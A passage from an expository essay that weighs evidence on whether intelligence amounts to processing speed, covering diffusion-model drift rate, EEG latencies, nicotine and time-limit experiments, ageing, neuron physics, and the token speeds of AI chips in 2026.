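Drift rate could also explain what psychologists call the *worst performance rule*: a person's slow responses correlate more strongly with intelligence than their fast ones do. Lerche and colleagues cite a finding that a change in drift rate typically shifts a person's slow responses (slower than 90% of their responses) four times as much as their fast ones (slower than only 10%). A lower drift rate that added 20 milliseconds to the fast responses would add about 80 to the slow ones. If intelligent people have higher drift rates, their advantage should show mainly in their slow responses.

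Dutilh, Vandekerckhove and colleagues (2017) tested this in *A test of the diffusion model explanation for the worst performance rule*. They had 916 people in Berlin and Basel judge whether grids of 100 dots contained more black or more white dots. They measured ability as a working memory score, not IQ, although scores on the same memory tests correlate 0.67 with Raven's matrices.

The researchers registered their predictions and methods before they analysed the data. The colleague who fitted the model worked at first with a copy of the data in which the memory scores had been shuffled, and so could correct problems in the plan without knowing which choices would favour the predictions.

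The rule did not hold. The data were 64 times as probable without the rule as with it for easy images, and 222 times for hard ones. These figures were so large partly because the researchers had assumed in their plan that people with better memories would respond sooner, when they were, if anything, slightly slower. Without that assumption, the figures fell to about 6 and 20, which still counted against the rule. The researchers also considered whether careful people might respond slowly and do well on memory tests, which could hide a real effect. The rule still did not hold when they compared people with similar levels of caution.

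Drift rate nevertheless correlated with working memory, at 0.24 for easy images and 0.28 for hard ones. This link must have come mainly from accuracy, because people with better memories were more accurate but no quicker. Dutilh and colleagues still took it as support for a processing speed shared by both tasks, an interpretation that needs a closer look.

### Speed or efficiency

The diffusion model has only one running total. Evidence for the correct answer moves it one way and evidence for the wrong answer moves it the other way, so drift rate reflects the difference between the two. A person could take in information very quickly and still have a low drift rate if much of that information was irrelevant.

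Weigard, Molloy and colleagues (2026), in *The diffusion model’s drift rate parameter primarily reflects efficiency, rather than speed*, separated the two possibilities with a model in which evidence for each of two answers accumulates separately, at its own rate. The person gives the answer whose evidence reaches a threshold first. The *speed* of accumulation is the average of the two rates, and its *efficiency* is the rate for the correct answer minus the rate for the wrong one.

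Suppose a person's rates are 3 for the correct answer and 1 for the wrong one, so that speed and efficiency are both 2. Rates of 4 and 2 would raise speed to 3 and leave efficiency at 2. Rates of 3.5 and 0.5 would raise efficiency to 3 and leave speed at 2. In the researchers' simulations, changes in speed affected almost nothing but response times, and changes in efficiency mainly affected accuracy.

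They fitted both models to data from three groups. About 1,070 adults aged 22 to 35 came from the Human Connectome Project, a large brain-imaging study, and about 9,200 children aged 9 and 10 came from a US study of adolescent development. Both groups did two versions of a picture task. In the "0-back" version, the person sees a target picture and then says whether each later picture matches it. In the "2-back" version, the person says whether each picture is the same as the one two places earlier, which requires constantly updating working memory. The third group, 226 adults recruited online, judged whether a display contained more or fewer than 50 asterisks.

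Among the adults and children who did the picture tasks, drift rate correlated above 0.80 with efficiency, so drift rate could almost substitute for efficiency. In the asterisk task, the correlation was 0.59. Across all the tasks, drift rate correlated only 0.14 to 0.35 with speed.

The adults and children in the two large studies also took a set of tests that gives a total score for cognitive ability. The table shows how much of the variation in that score was associated with efficiency and with speed when the researchers considered both together.

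| Group and task | Efficiency | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, 0-back | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| Adults, 2-back | 20.5% | 0.2% |
| Children, 0-back | 14.8% | 0.3% |
| Children, 2-back | 20.2% | 0.6% |

Results for separate tests of working memory, mental flexibility and resistance to distraction were similar but weaker. Efficiency accounted for 1% to 11% of the variation, and speed for less than 1% every time. The margins of error for speed always included zero, but in one case they reached about 5%, so a small effect is possible.

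Efficiency is not an especially good predictor of ability. Four-choice reaction time accounted for 24% of the variation in reasoning scores in the Glasgow study of 900 people, more than efficiency did in any of these groups. In Weigard and colleagues' data, the predictive power came from favouring relevant over irrelevant information, and hardly at all from gathering all kinds of information faster.

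The conclusion depends on the models being roughly right. The race model reproduced people's answers and times well. The diffusion model overestimated accuracy on part of the 2-back task, where efficiency predicted ability best, but the efficiency figures don't depend on that model. Weigard and colleagues say the meaning of the speed measure is unsettled, since other researchers have interpreted it as urgency or arousal. The weaker results from the asterisk task could reflect the different kind of judgement or a narrower range of ability among people who take part in online studies.

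A further limit is that Weigard and colleagues set the race model's units by fixing the trial-to-trial variation in the rate for the correct answer at 1. If everything in a person's decision process ran twice as fast, including that variation, the person's two estimated rates would stay the same and the estimated threshold would halve. A uniformly faster brain would therefore look like a less cautious one. The results are good evidence against one meaning of mental speed, but they do not rule out a benefit from running the whole process faster.

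Researchers have commonly called drift rate a speed. Lerche and colleagues treat it as a pure measure of the speed of information processing, and Weigard used similar language in an earlier paper. The disagreement is partly about words. Drift rate is an amount of evidence per second, and raising it does shorten decisions. But it can also rise because the evidence is better, without the brain processing it any faster, and calling drift rate a speed obscures that possibility.

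Calling drift rate a speed also affects the dispute over whether attention tests measure anything but speed. In describing that dispute, Robison and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Löffler and colleagues, *The common factor of executive functions measures nothing but speed of information uptake*. (Executive functions are abilities such as resisting distraction and switching between tasks.) Weigard and colleagues list Löffler and colleagues among the researchers who call drift rate a speed. If drift rate mostly measures how well people separate relevant from irrelevant information, "speed of information uptake" is close to what Tsukahara and colleagues mean by control of attention, and the two sides may be giving different names to much the same ability.

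### The timing of brain waves

Brain recordings measure processing time more directly. An electroencephalogram, or EEG, picks up voltage changes at the scalp. Averaging recordings from many trials cancels out unrelated activity and leaves a wave with a series of peaks. Researchers label each peak P or N, for positive or negative, followed by a number giving its approximate delay in milliseconds after the signal. The early peaks reflect the first stages of processing an image, and the later ones reflect stages that involve attention and memory.

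Schubert, Hagemann and Frischkorn (2017), in *Is General Intelligence Little More Than the Speed of Higher-Order Processing?*, recorded these waves in 122 people aged 18 to 60. In two sessions about eight months apart, participants responded to a cross in one of up to four squares, said whether a digit had appeared in a list they had just seen, and decided whether two letters matched. In a separate session, they took Raven's matrices and a 45-part intelligence test.

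The later peaks in the brain's electrical response (P200, N200 and P300) came sooner in more intelligent people. Their timing correlated −0.89 with *g*, which corresponds to about 80% of the variation. For ordinary reaction times in the same tasks, quickness correlated 0.43 with *g*. The earlier peaks (P100 and N100) came slightly later in more intelligent people, with a correlation of +0.33. This pattern does not fit a general advantage throughout the brain, such as faster conduction along nerve fibres, which should make all the peaks come sooner.

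A correlation of −0.89 is very strong, but it is an estimate of what error-free measurements would show. The actual reliability of individual latencies was 0.27 to 0.42 for the early peaks and 0.46 to 0.66 for the later ones, all below the 0.70 that Robison and colleagues treat as acceptable. When reliability is that low, the estimate depends heavily on the statistical model used to remove the error. The model that produced −0.89 scored 0.83 on one common index of fit, short of the 0.90 that Schubert and colleagues had set as acceptable, but it passed on a second index. A simpler model gave a correlation of −0.78, or 61% shared variation.

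Neither the mix of ages nor the intelligence test's processing-speed component explains the strong correlation. It was still −0.89 after adjusting for age, and −0.83 using only the measures of reasoning.

The same laboratory later tried to confirm the result with 148 people. In *How robust is the relationship between neural processing speed and cognitive abilities?*, Schubert, Löffler and colleagues (2022) found correlations between −0.49 and −0.78, or 24% to 61% of the variation, again after removing measurement error. About half of the stable differences in people's latencies were unrelated to ability. A different research group, Kapanci, Merks and colleagues (2019), in *On the Relationship between P3 Latency and Mental Ability*, describe the support for a link between the P300 and ability as inconsistent. The relationship is probably real, but the phrase "little more than speed" overstates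 it.

An earlier peak also doesn't have to mean faster neurons. Schubert and colleagues suggest that the P300 comes sooner in intelligent people because their brains suppress irrelevant activity more quickly, which lets information pass efficiently from the front of the brain to areas that store it. The different results for early and late peaks fit this explanation better than they fit a general advantage in signalling speed, but the early latencies were too unreliable to settle the matter. Schubert and colleagues also accept that a third factor could explain the correlation, and they proposed drug experiments as one way to find out. Researchers have since tried this with nicotine.

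### Slower on hard problems

All of these tasks take at most a few seconds. On longer problems, people with higher scores can be slower than everybody else. Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023), in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, examined data from 1,176 adults in the Human Connectome Project, the same source as Weigard and colleagues' adult group. The participants had taken an untimed test of 24 pattern puzzles similar to Raven's matrices.

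People with higher *g* did better on two separate tests of processing speed, with correlations of 0.43 and 0.25, but they took longer to reach correct answers on the puzzles. A person's median time for a correct answer correlated 0.50 with *g* and 0.72 with the number of correct answers.

The test's design could produce this result by itself. The puzzles get harder, and the test ends after five wrong answers in a row, so high scorers reach harder puzzles, which take everyone longer. Schirner and colleagues therefore compared times on each puzzle separately. High scorers were quicker on the first eight puzzles and slower on the other sixteen.

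Even this comparison has a weakness, because it includes only correct answers. When low scorers get a very hard puzzle right, they are more likely to have guessed, and guessing is quick. Some of the difference may therefore be between people who worked the puzzle out and people who gave up and guessed. High scorers would still owe some of their success to spending more time on the problem, which in the diffusion model would look more like wide boundaries than a high drift rate.

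Schirner and colleagues looked for a cause in the brain by simulating 650 of the participants' brains, each divided into 379 regions. In the simulations, stronger synchrony between regions made decisions slower and more accurate, because the circuits gathered evidence for longer before producing an answer.

The link to real people is much weaker. How closely activity in different brain regions rises and falls together correlated only 0.13 with the time people took on the puzzles, and did not correlate significantly with *g*. Schirner and colleagues acknowledge that their mechanism may be one of an unlimited number that would fit the data.

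## Experiments and ageing studies: does changing speed change intelligence?

One explanation of why quick people do better on IQ tests compares the brain to a computer. According to *Binet's Error*, a paper on how intelligence develops, supporters of this theory supposed that everyone runs much the same program on simple tasks, and that more intelligent people have faster processors. If they are right, speeding up a person's processor should raise their scores.

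The rival explanation is that something else, such as a well-connected brain, makes people both quick and good at reasoning. Both explanations predict the same correlation, so only a change in speed, with everything else kept the same, can tell them apart. Intelligence scores should then change if speed causes intelligence, but not if a third factor causes both.

No available method changes a person's speed and nothing else, so researchers have had to rely on drugs, time limits, practice and the slowing that comes with age.

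### Nicotine

Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018), in *Faster, but not smarter*, used nicotine patches to increase people's processing speed. Their 47 participants took the tests both with nicotine and with a placebo, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which patch was in use. Because each participant was compared with themselves, lasting differences between people, including differences in brain structure, could not explain the results.

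The speed test was the Sternberg memory-scanning task, the test of remembering a short list of digits that the same laboratory had used in its 2017 study. The researchers also recorded the P300, one of the later peaks in the brain's electrical response. Their conference summary, *Faster equals smarter?*, gives these results:

| Measure | F(1, 43) | p | Variation due to nicotine (ω²) |
|---|---|---|---|
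| Reaction time | 5.29 | 0.026 | 8% |
| P300 delay | 7.32 | 0.010 | 12% |
| Intelligence-test score | 3.25 | 0.078 | 5% |

Reactions were faster with nicotine, and the P300 came sooner. The difference in test scores missed the usual threshold of *p* < 0.05, where *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if nicotine did nothing. Schubert and colleagues concluded that nicotine had no effect on intelligence.

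That conclusion is too strong. The estimated effect on test scores was more than half as large as the effect on reaction time, and a *p* of 0.078 is only slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold. The summary also does not give the direction of the effect, and an F value is the same whether scores rise or fall. If scores rose, the trial weakly supports the theory it was meant to refute.

The trial was also small. A rough calculation shows what it could have detected:

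1. The square root of F, divided by the square root of the number of people, gives the average change as a fraction of the spread in people's changes. For reaction time this is 2.30 ÷ 6.86 = 0.34.
2. Suppose that people's results in the two conditions correlate 0.8. The spread in their changes is then √(2 × 0.2) = 0.63 of the spread between people, so nicotine shortened reaction times by 0.34 × 0.63 = 0.21 standard deviations.
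3. In the 2017 study, quickness in tasks like this one correlated 0.43 with *g*. If speed caused all of that correlation, scores should rise by 0.21 × 0.43 = 0.09 standard deviations, or 1.4 IQ points.

If test scores also correlate 0.8 between the two conditions, a trial with 47 people would detect a gain of 1.4 points only about one time in six. Detecting it four times in five would take about 380 people.

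The idea that intelligence is mostly speed predicts a bigger gain. The 2017 study's correlation between *g* and the timing of the later peaks was −0.89. If that correlation were causal, and nicotine sped up all the later stages of processing as much as it sped up the P300, the same arithmetic would predict a gain of 0.39 × 0.63 × 0.89 = 0.22 standard deviations, or 3.3 points. The trial had about a two-in-three chance of detecting a gain of that size. The actual difference was about 2.5 points, give or take 2.8. If scores rose by that much, the result is compatible with either predicted gain and with no gain, but if they fell, it counts against both predictions.

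Schubert and colleagues suggest that structural properties of the brain affect both speed and intelligence. This explanation fits the result, because a nicotine patch would not change the brain's structure within a few hours. Any other factor that affects both speed and intelligence, and that nicotine leaves unchanged, would fit the result too.

Earlier experiments with nicotine, by contrast, had produced the results that the faster-processor theory predicts. *Smoking and Raven IQ* (Stough, Mangan and colleagues, 1994) found that people scored significantly higher on the advanced version of Raven's matrices in a smoking session than in a non-smoking session. *Effects of nicotine on perceptual speed* (Stough, Mangan and colleagues, 1995) found that inspection time was shorter after a cigarette containing 0.8 milligrams of nicotine than after sham smoking or no smoking.

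But people know whether they have just smoked, and those who expect a cigarette to help may try harder. Smokers might also do badly in the comparison session because they want a cigarette. Bates and Eysenck tested this second possibility in 88 people in *A comparison of the information processing rates of non-smokers and cigarette-deprived smokers*. Smokers who had gone without nicotine for at least two hours did not differ significantly from non-smokers in reaction time or inspection time. This makes withdrawal a less likely explanation, although two hours is a short deprivation period.

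Nicotine probably improves performance on some simple tasks. *Meta-analysis of the acute effects of nicotine and smoking on human performance* found benefits in six areas, with effect sizes between 0.16 and 0.44, and attributed them to more than relief from withdrawal. The six areas included fine movement, attention and short-term memory, but not reasoning. This breadth makes it hard to use nicotine to test the effect of speed, because if a smoker's Raven's score goes up, better attention could be the reason.

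Nicotine may also make people hasty. Science Norway's *Nicotine worsens processing ability* reports a University of Copenhagen experiment in which 24 non-smokers gave faster but worse answers after taking nicotine. In the diffusion model, this would appear as less caution, which is not expected to raise IQ. In Schubert and colleagues' trial, however, the P300 came earlier after nicotine, which suggests that haste does not fully explain the effect there.

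In a further experiment, reported in *Nicotine and Cognition in Cognitively Normal Older Adults*, a nicotine nasal spray improved the results of people who had done worst on the placebo and impaired those of people who had done best. Chance alone could produce much of this pattern, even if nicotine doesn't help most the people who need it most. Some people do badly on a given day because they are unlucky or tired, and they will tend to do better on another day with or without nicotine. The reverse applies to the best performers.

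### Time limits

Someone who thinks twice as fast can do as much thinking in 10 minutes as another person does in 20. Giving people more time therefore imitates one effect of making them faster, and it's much easier.

In *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, Gonthier (2023) randomly assigned 295 French students to take 18 of the advanced Raven's puzzles with no time limit, a 20-minute limit or a 10-minute limit.

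| Time limit | Average time used | Puzzles not reached | Accuracy compared with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 minutes | – | – |
| 20 minutes | 10.1 minutes | 0.2% | 0.35 standard deviations lower |
| 10 minutes | 8.0 minutes | 2.2% | 0.59 standard deviations lower |

These differences would equal about 5 and 9 IQ points if the students varied as much as the general population, and somewhat fewer if they varied less.

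Lack of time can't explain the 5-point drop. Twenty minutes was enough for almost everyone, and the average student in that group finished with half the time left. Students with a limit hurried from the very first puzzle. They were also less accurate than students without a limit who had spent equally long on a puzzle, so the pressure itself caused some of the drop. *The myth that slow test‐takers are worse students* (Weiner, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result with trainee doctors. All had the same time to diagnose a set of cases, but those who saw signals suggesting that they were behind schedule made 37% more errors. Experiments with time limits therefore tend to exaggerate the effect of having less time.

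The students with no time limit are a better guide to the value of extra speed. They stopped after about 12 minutes, even though they had solved only about a third of the last six puzzles. Faster brains would have raised their scores only if the students had used the time saved to keep thinking, and there is some evidence that extra thinking time brings diminishing returns. Time limits reduced the time students spent on hard puzzles much more than on easy ones, yet accuracy fell by about the same amount on both.

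Time limits like these lower most people's scores without much changing their ranking. Gonthier's review of earlier work found that scores on timed and untimed versions of Raven's matrices correlate very strongly. In his own experiment, students with better working memory were more accurate by similar amounts in all three groups. However, more able students slowed down on the hardest puzzles when they had no limit, and mostly did not under the 10-minute limit. The shortest limit also reduced the reliability of the scores to below 0.70.

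Some researchers think time limits do more harm than this. In *Four Empirically Based Reasons Not to Administer Time-Limited Tests*, Gernsbacher, Soicher and Becker-Blease (2020) reviewed research on timed and untimed exams and argued that time limits make exams less valid, reliable, inclusive and fair. Weiner and colleagues, who include Gernsbacher, say that when everyone has time to finish, the last students to hand in their papers do as well on average as the first. Stopping the exam early makes slower students look less able than they are.

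This is compatible with Gonthier's results, because a time limit changes the ranking only if it stops some people and not others. Even with a 10-minute limit, 84 of his 99 students reached every puzzle. Speed also matters more when the work is urgent. Weiner and colleagues found one study in which faster trainee doctors were more accurate, but those trainees had to deal with 25 written emergency cases in 30 minutes.

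Time limits explain a small part of the correlation between quickness and IQ. Borter, Schlegel and Troche (*How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed...*, 2023) gave 200 people a timed reasoning test and a reaction-time task with one, two or four possible signals. Reaction time correlated −0.42 with reasoning, and the correlation was slightly weaker after they used the pattern of unanswered questions to remove the effect of the time limit. Reasoning was then related only to how much people slowed down as the number of signals grew, and not to their basic speed. This resembles the old hypothesis about the slope in Hick's formula, which Jensen's results had not supported.

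Earlier comparisons of timed and untimed tests gave mixed results. Borter and colleagues describe one with 367 people in which speed was more closely related to timed than to untimed reasoning, and another in which the link was slightly, but not significantly, stronger for untimed tests. In both, quick people did better even without a time limit, so time limits cannot fully explain the correlation.

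### Practice

Practice mostly makes people quicker at the task they practised, not quicker in general, so it is not a good test of the faster-processor theory. Weiner and colleagues cite a classic experiment in which people trained to press one set of keys rapidly. When they switched to new digits, letters and symbols, they were no faster than people who had not trained.

If speed gained on one keyboard task doesn't carry over to another, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to reasoning. But the experiment is weak evidence against the theory, since the training left people's general speed unchanged.

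### Salthouse's theory of ageing

Ageing slows people on a wide range of tasks. Older adults also tend to do worse on unfamiliar reasoning problems, and the psychologist Timothy Salthouse proposed that the slowing causes much of this decline. *The Processing-Speed Theory of Adult Age Differences in Cognition* (1996) describes two ways it could do so.

He called one the *limited time mechanism*. Suppose a problem takes 20 mental steps and must be solved in 60 seconds. Someone who takes 2.5 seconds a step finishes in 50 seconds, but someone who takes 4 seconds a step completes only 15 steps before time runs out. The slower person's early steps use up the time needed for the later, more complex ones.

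The other is the *simultaneity mechanism*. Many problems require a person to combine several results, and a result held in memory fades. If it lasts 10 seconds, a person who takes 2.5 seconds a step can complete four more steps before losing it, but a person who takes 4 seconds can complete only two. The slower person may therefore lose the early result before the later one is ready.

Extra time should remove the limited-time problem but not the simultaneity problem, because memories keep fading while the person works. Gonthier's experiment therefore tests only the limited-time half of the theory.

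The difference also matters for premise 4, the claim that a machine could think a person's thoughts far faster. A machine that ran an entire human mind at ten times the speed would also make its memories fade ten times as fast. It would still lose an early result after the same number of steps, so it would gain nothing from the simultaneity mechanism. To benefit, it would need faster steps without faster forgetting, which would change the mind's design as well as its speed.

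The statistics seem at first to support Salthouse. In *Disentangling the Effects of Processing Speed on the Association between Age Differences...*, Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2019) cite a review of 91 studies in which processing speed shared 71% to 79% of the age-related variation in mental abilities. If age accounted for 10% of the variation in reasoning scores, for example, it would account for only 2% to 3% after adjusting for speed.

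But most such figures come from comparing people of different ages at one time, and those people also grew up in different decades. Some studies that followed the same people as they aged found much less overlap between changes in speed and changes in ability. Working memory and the sharpness of the senses also share a good deal of the age-related variation in intelligence. If many parts of the nervous system deteriorate together, any one of them will appear to explain the others. Slowing could then be an early symptom of the decline rather than its cause.

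Scores on tests that depend on knowledge, such as vocabulary, keep rising until people are in their sixties, although reactions start to slow in middle age. Even if Salthouse is right about reasoning, people can keep gaining knowledge as their brains slow.

### What slows down with age

In the diffusion model, an older person's slower response could come from slower thinking, greater caution, or a longer non-decision time, which is the part of the response spent taking in the signal and pressing the button.

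von Krause, Lerche and colleagues (2020), in *Do Non-Decision Times Mediate the Association between Age and Intelligence**...*, separated these possibilities using the 18 tasks from Lerche and colleagues' study of drift rate and *g*. The 123 people in their analysis were between 18 and 62. Older people were generally more cautious and had longer non-decision times, but drift rate had no consistent relation to age across the tasks.

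This agrees with *Age differences in diffusion model parameters* (Theisen, Lerche and colleagues, 2020), a review of 25 samples. Older adults had slightly lower drift rates in memory and simple perception tasks, but slightly higher ones when deciding whether strings of letters were words, probably because they had larger vocabularies.

In 2022, the same group published results from a much larger sample of people aged 10 to 80, who sorted items into categories as fast as they could in a test of racial associations. According to the summary by Sanches, Cryns and colleagues (2026) in *Age-related processes impacting cognitive processing speed across an older adult cohort*, caution and non-decision time again increased with age, but drift rate began to fall only at about 60.

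If ageing simply made the brain run slower, every part of a decision would take longer, including the build-up of random noise. A 20% slowdown would raise non-decision time by 20% and boundary separation (the measure of caution) by about 10%, and would lower drift rate by about 9%. Before 60, the first two rise but drift rate does not fall. This suggests that people mostly become more careful and slower to see the stimulus and press the key, but do not think more slowly.

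A 2025 study by Kelber and colleagues, cited by Sanches and colleagues, found all three changes in 1,800 people aged 21 to 80. In a task that required people to ignore conflicting information, drift rate fell with age while caution and non-decision time rose. When Sanches and colleagues tested healthy people aged 53 to 95, the effect of age on drift rate depended on the task. Older participants had lower drift rates when they recognised emotions in faces and when they did a memory task, but not when they chose between a small sum of money now and a larger one later. Even where drift rate falls, the cause may be worse evidence rather than slower processing, since Weigard and colleagues found that drift rate mainly reflects efficiency.

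Non-decision time also accounted for most of the age differences in intelligence that von Krause and colleagues examined. This is surprising, because seeing a signal and pressing a button have little to do with reasoning. Schubert and colleagues found much the same in 223 people in their 2019 paper. Von Krause and colleagues discuss two explanations. One is that ageing affects regions at the front of the brain that help both to prepare movements and to reason. The other is that the intelligence test has strict time limits and people write their answers by hand, so part of the apparent decline in intelligence could be slower handwriting.

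The first explanation resembles the one Schubert and colleagues gave for their nicotine result, that brain structure affects both speed and intelligence. Sanches and colleagues looked for a structural cause of slowing in the brain's white matter, the bundles of fibres that connect brain regions. They found a sign that white matter might explain part of the link between age and drift rate in emotion recognition, but it disappeared when they corrected for the number of tests they had run.

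## Physical measurements: from neurons and transistors to steps of thought

Studies of people cover only small differences in speed. The gap between neurons and transistors is far larger, and measurements of brains and chips show how much of it remains once these parts are combined to carry out a useful step of thought.

### What limits a neuron

A neuron receives signals from other cells through contact points called synapses. Each signal nudges the voltage across the neuron's outer membrane up or down. If the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, which travels along its axon and releases chemicals at the synapses with the next cells. The chemicals have to cross a small gap before they affect those cells.

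Proteins called ion channels produce the spike by opening to let charged atoms of sodium or potassium through the membrane. After a spike, the sodium channels stop working for about a millisecond. No input can make the neuron fire during this *refractory period*, so it can't fire more than about 1,000 times a second. The fastest cell that Wang and colleagues recorded fired at 641 Hz, or once every 1.6 milliseconds, which is close to that limit.

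Noise and energy make it hard to improve on this design. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, ion channels are so small that heat alone can knock them open or shut. Stiffer channel proteins would be more reliable, but opening them would take more energy. Instead, neurons use many unreliable channels at once, so the errors mostly cancel out.

The need for many channels also limits how thin an axon can be. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that an axon 150 to 200 nanometres across has so few channels that one channel opening by accident can set off a spike. The brain's thinnest axons are close to this limit and probably produce about six accidental spikes a second. Slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100 a second.

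Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and raises the speed by only about 40%. Thicker axons also take up more room, which pushes cells further apart, so signals have further to travel. The brain is slow partly because it runs on about 20 watts, which is already a fifth of the energy that the body burns at rest.

### What one spike does

A transistor has one control input, which switches a current on or off. A neuron combines about a thousand inputs of different strengths. The simplest way for a chip to imitate this is to multiply each input by a number representing the strength of its synapse, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. A circuit that multiplies two numbers contains thousands of transistors, so a thousand of them, one for each input, contain millions.

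But a job that needs millions of transistors can use many of them at the same time. The chip can do all thousand multiplications at once, then add the results in pairs, which leaves 500 numbers, then 250, and so on down to one. Ten rounds of addition are enough, because ten doublings make 1,024. With the multiplication and the final comparison, that makes 12 operations in a row. If each takes about eight ticks of the clock, the total is just under 100 ticks.

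This is well within the 1,000 switches in a row that Yudkowsky and Soares allowed for each spike in their 10,000-fold estimate. But a real neuron may do more than add and compare, because the branches that collect its inputs may also process them. A faithful imitation would then need more switches in a row.

### The 100-step argument

Bostrom's point about a hundred sequential steps has a precedent from 1982, when the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard used it to rule out some theories of how the mind works. A person can recognise a familiar object in about half a second. A neuron needs about 5 milliseconds to take in its inputs and pass on a result. Therefore

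500 ms ÷ 5 ms = 100

and recognition can involve no more than about 100 neural steps in sequence. Computer programs of the time used millions of steps for similar tasks.

The brain can manage with so few steps because it works in parallel, but this parallelism also has a limit. *Computing with structured connectionist networks*, a paper on computer models built from many simple units, points out that the brain has about 100 billion neurons and that each eye has more than a million cells sending signals to the brain. A million cells can be paired in about 500 billion ways, so the brain can't have a separate neuron for every line that might join two points in the image and has to represent lines using fewer neurons.

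The argument applies only to quick tasks, because somebody who works on a puzzle for ten minutes has time for 120,000 neural steps in sequence. The number of sequential steps the brain can take in a quick task is about the same as the number in a large language model.

### From clock ticks to tokens

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose the next token, the model represents the text so far as numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies these numbers by large tables of stored numbers called *weights*, an operation called matrix multiplication. The layers have to run in order, and each token depends on the ones before it, so serial speed limits how fast a model can write.

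*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimated this rate in 2024 for the A100, a Nvidia chip for AI with a clock rate of 1.41 GHz:

1. One tick of the clock lasts 0.7 nanoseconds.
2. Fetching data from the nearest store on the chip takes about 30 ticks, and from the next nearest 200 to 350.
3. These and other delays add up, so even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks.
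4. A multiplication large enough to keep the chip busy takes about 100 microseconds, or 141,000 ticks.
5. A large model has about 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications in sequence. That makes 200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds a token, or 50 tokens a second.

A token therefore took about 28 million clock ticks. A matrix multiplication is a closer match for a neural step than a tick is, because it updates a whole layer of units at once. Each multiplication took the chip 100 microseconds, and a neural step takes 5 milliseconds, so the chip's steps were 50 times as fast as the brain's. Bostrom had compared clock rate with firing rate and got a ratio of 10 million.

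Erdil's lower limit of 20 milliseconds depends on the assumption in step 4 that the chip's owner wants to keep the chip busy. If each multiplication took 4.5 microseconds, the same chain would take 0.9 milliseconds, and the model would write more than 1,000 tokens a second. Dividing the model among many chips is one way to reduce each chip's share of the work. Commercial services already exceeded 50 tokens a second in 2024. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, cites top rates on Nvidia chips of about 150 tokens a second for a model with 70 billion weights and 400 for one with 8 billion.

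### Why memory sets the pace

Most AI chips keep a model's weights in separate memory next to the processor and have to fetch all the weights they need for every token. For a model on a single chip, Erdil takes the time per token to be the larger of two quantities:

fetching time = bytes of weights ÷ bytes fetched per second

arithmetic time = 2 × number of weights × number of requests ÷ operations per second

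The factor of 2 is there because each weight needs one multiplication and one addition. Only the longer time counts, because the chip can fetch and calculate at the same time.

Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory and can read 3.3 terabytes a second from it. In its summary of the paper *Inference Economics of Language Models*, Epoch AI calculates that reading the whole memory takes 24 milliseconds, which allows 42 tokens a second. If the memory is full of one-byte weights, each token needs 160 billion operations. The H100 does about a million billion operations a second, so the arithmetic takes 0.16 milliseconds. The arithmetic circuits are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, and a faster clock would shorten only the arithmetic time.

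The owner can use the idle time to answer about 150 requests at once, since they can all share one reading of the weights. Throughput rises 150-fold, but no single answer arrives sooner.

Spreading the weights over several chips makes each answer faster, because each chip has less to read. But the chips have to combine their results after every multiplication, and this takes longer with more chips. The table applies Erdil's approximate formula to H100 chips running a model with 70 billion two-byte weights in 80 layers.

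| Chips | Fetching weights | Combining results | Total per token | Tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.6 ms | 0.6 ms | 11.2 ms | 89 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 4.3 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 6.2 ms | 162 |

Beyond about 26 chips, adding more makes the model slower. Engineers can reduce this slowdown by connecting large groups of chips differently, but they can't eliminate it. With the best number of chips, speed rises with roughly the cube root of memory speed, so memory that is eight times as fast only doubles the number of tokens per second.

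*Speculative decoding* avoids some of the waiting by having a small model guess the next few tokens. The large model checks them in one pass, so it reads its weights once for several tokens. Epoch AI says this can double the speed without making the output worse.

### The fastest chips in 2026

A more drastic solution is to keep the weights on the processor chip itself, in a fast kind of memory called SRAM. These are some of the highest rates that companies and testers published in 2026:

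| Hardware | Model | Tokens a second | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taalas HC1 | Llama 3.1 8B (8 billion weights) | 14,357–16,960 | Taalas |
| Nvidia Groq 3 LPX | Gemma 4 31B (31 billion weights) | 3,431 | Artificial Analysis |
| Amazon Trainium3SR | Ergo, a coding model | up to 2,200 | Amazon |
| Cerebras | Kimi K2.6 (a trillion weights) | 981 | Artificial Analysis |

The best-documented test is of Nvidia's system. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis sent 50 requests, one at a time, to a private server and took the median. Each request included 100,000 tokens of input text. The next fastest service produced 870 tokens a second, but many customers shared that public service, so the comparison favors Nvidia. At the conference where it presented the system, Nvidia also showed a rate of 10,996 tokens a second on the same model,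 which it described as self-reported.

The system has 256 chips with about half a gigabyte of SRAM each. Together they can read their entire memory in about 3 microseconds, while each token in the test took about 290 microseconds, so fetching weights was no longer the main delay.

According to NVIDIA, the remaining difficulty is coordination. In many systems, one chip has to request data, another has to confirm that the data are ready, and the transfer may then have to wait for a free link. For the small transfers involved in answering one person quickly, these steps can take longer than sending the data. NVIDIA's software schedules every transfer in advance to the exact clock tick, so the chips can skip these steps.

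Taalas went further and built the weights of one model into the chip's circuits. Financial Express (2026) gives the chip's size as 815 square millimetres and its power use as about 200 watts. The chip can run only that model, with small adjustments. Taalas says it can produce a chip for a new model in two months by changing two layers of metal. Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) reports that the chip maker AMD agreed to buy Taalas in August 2026.

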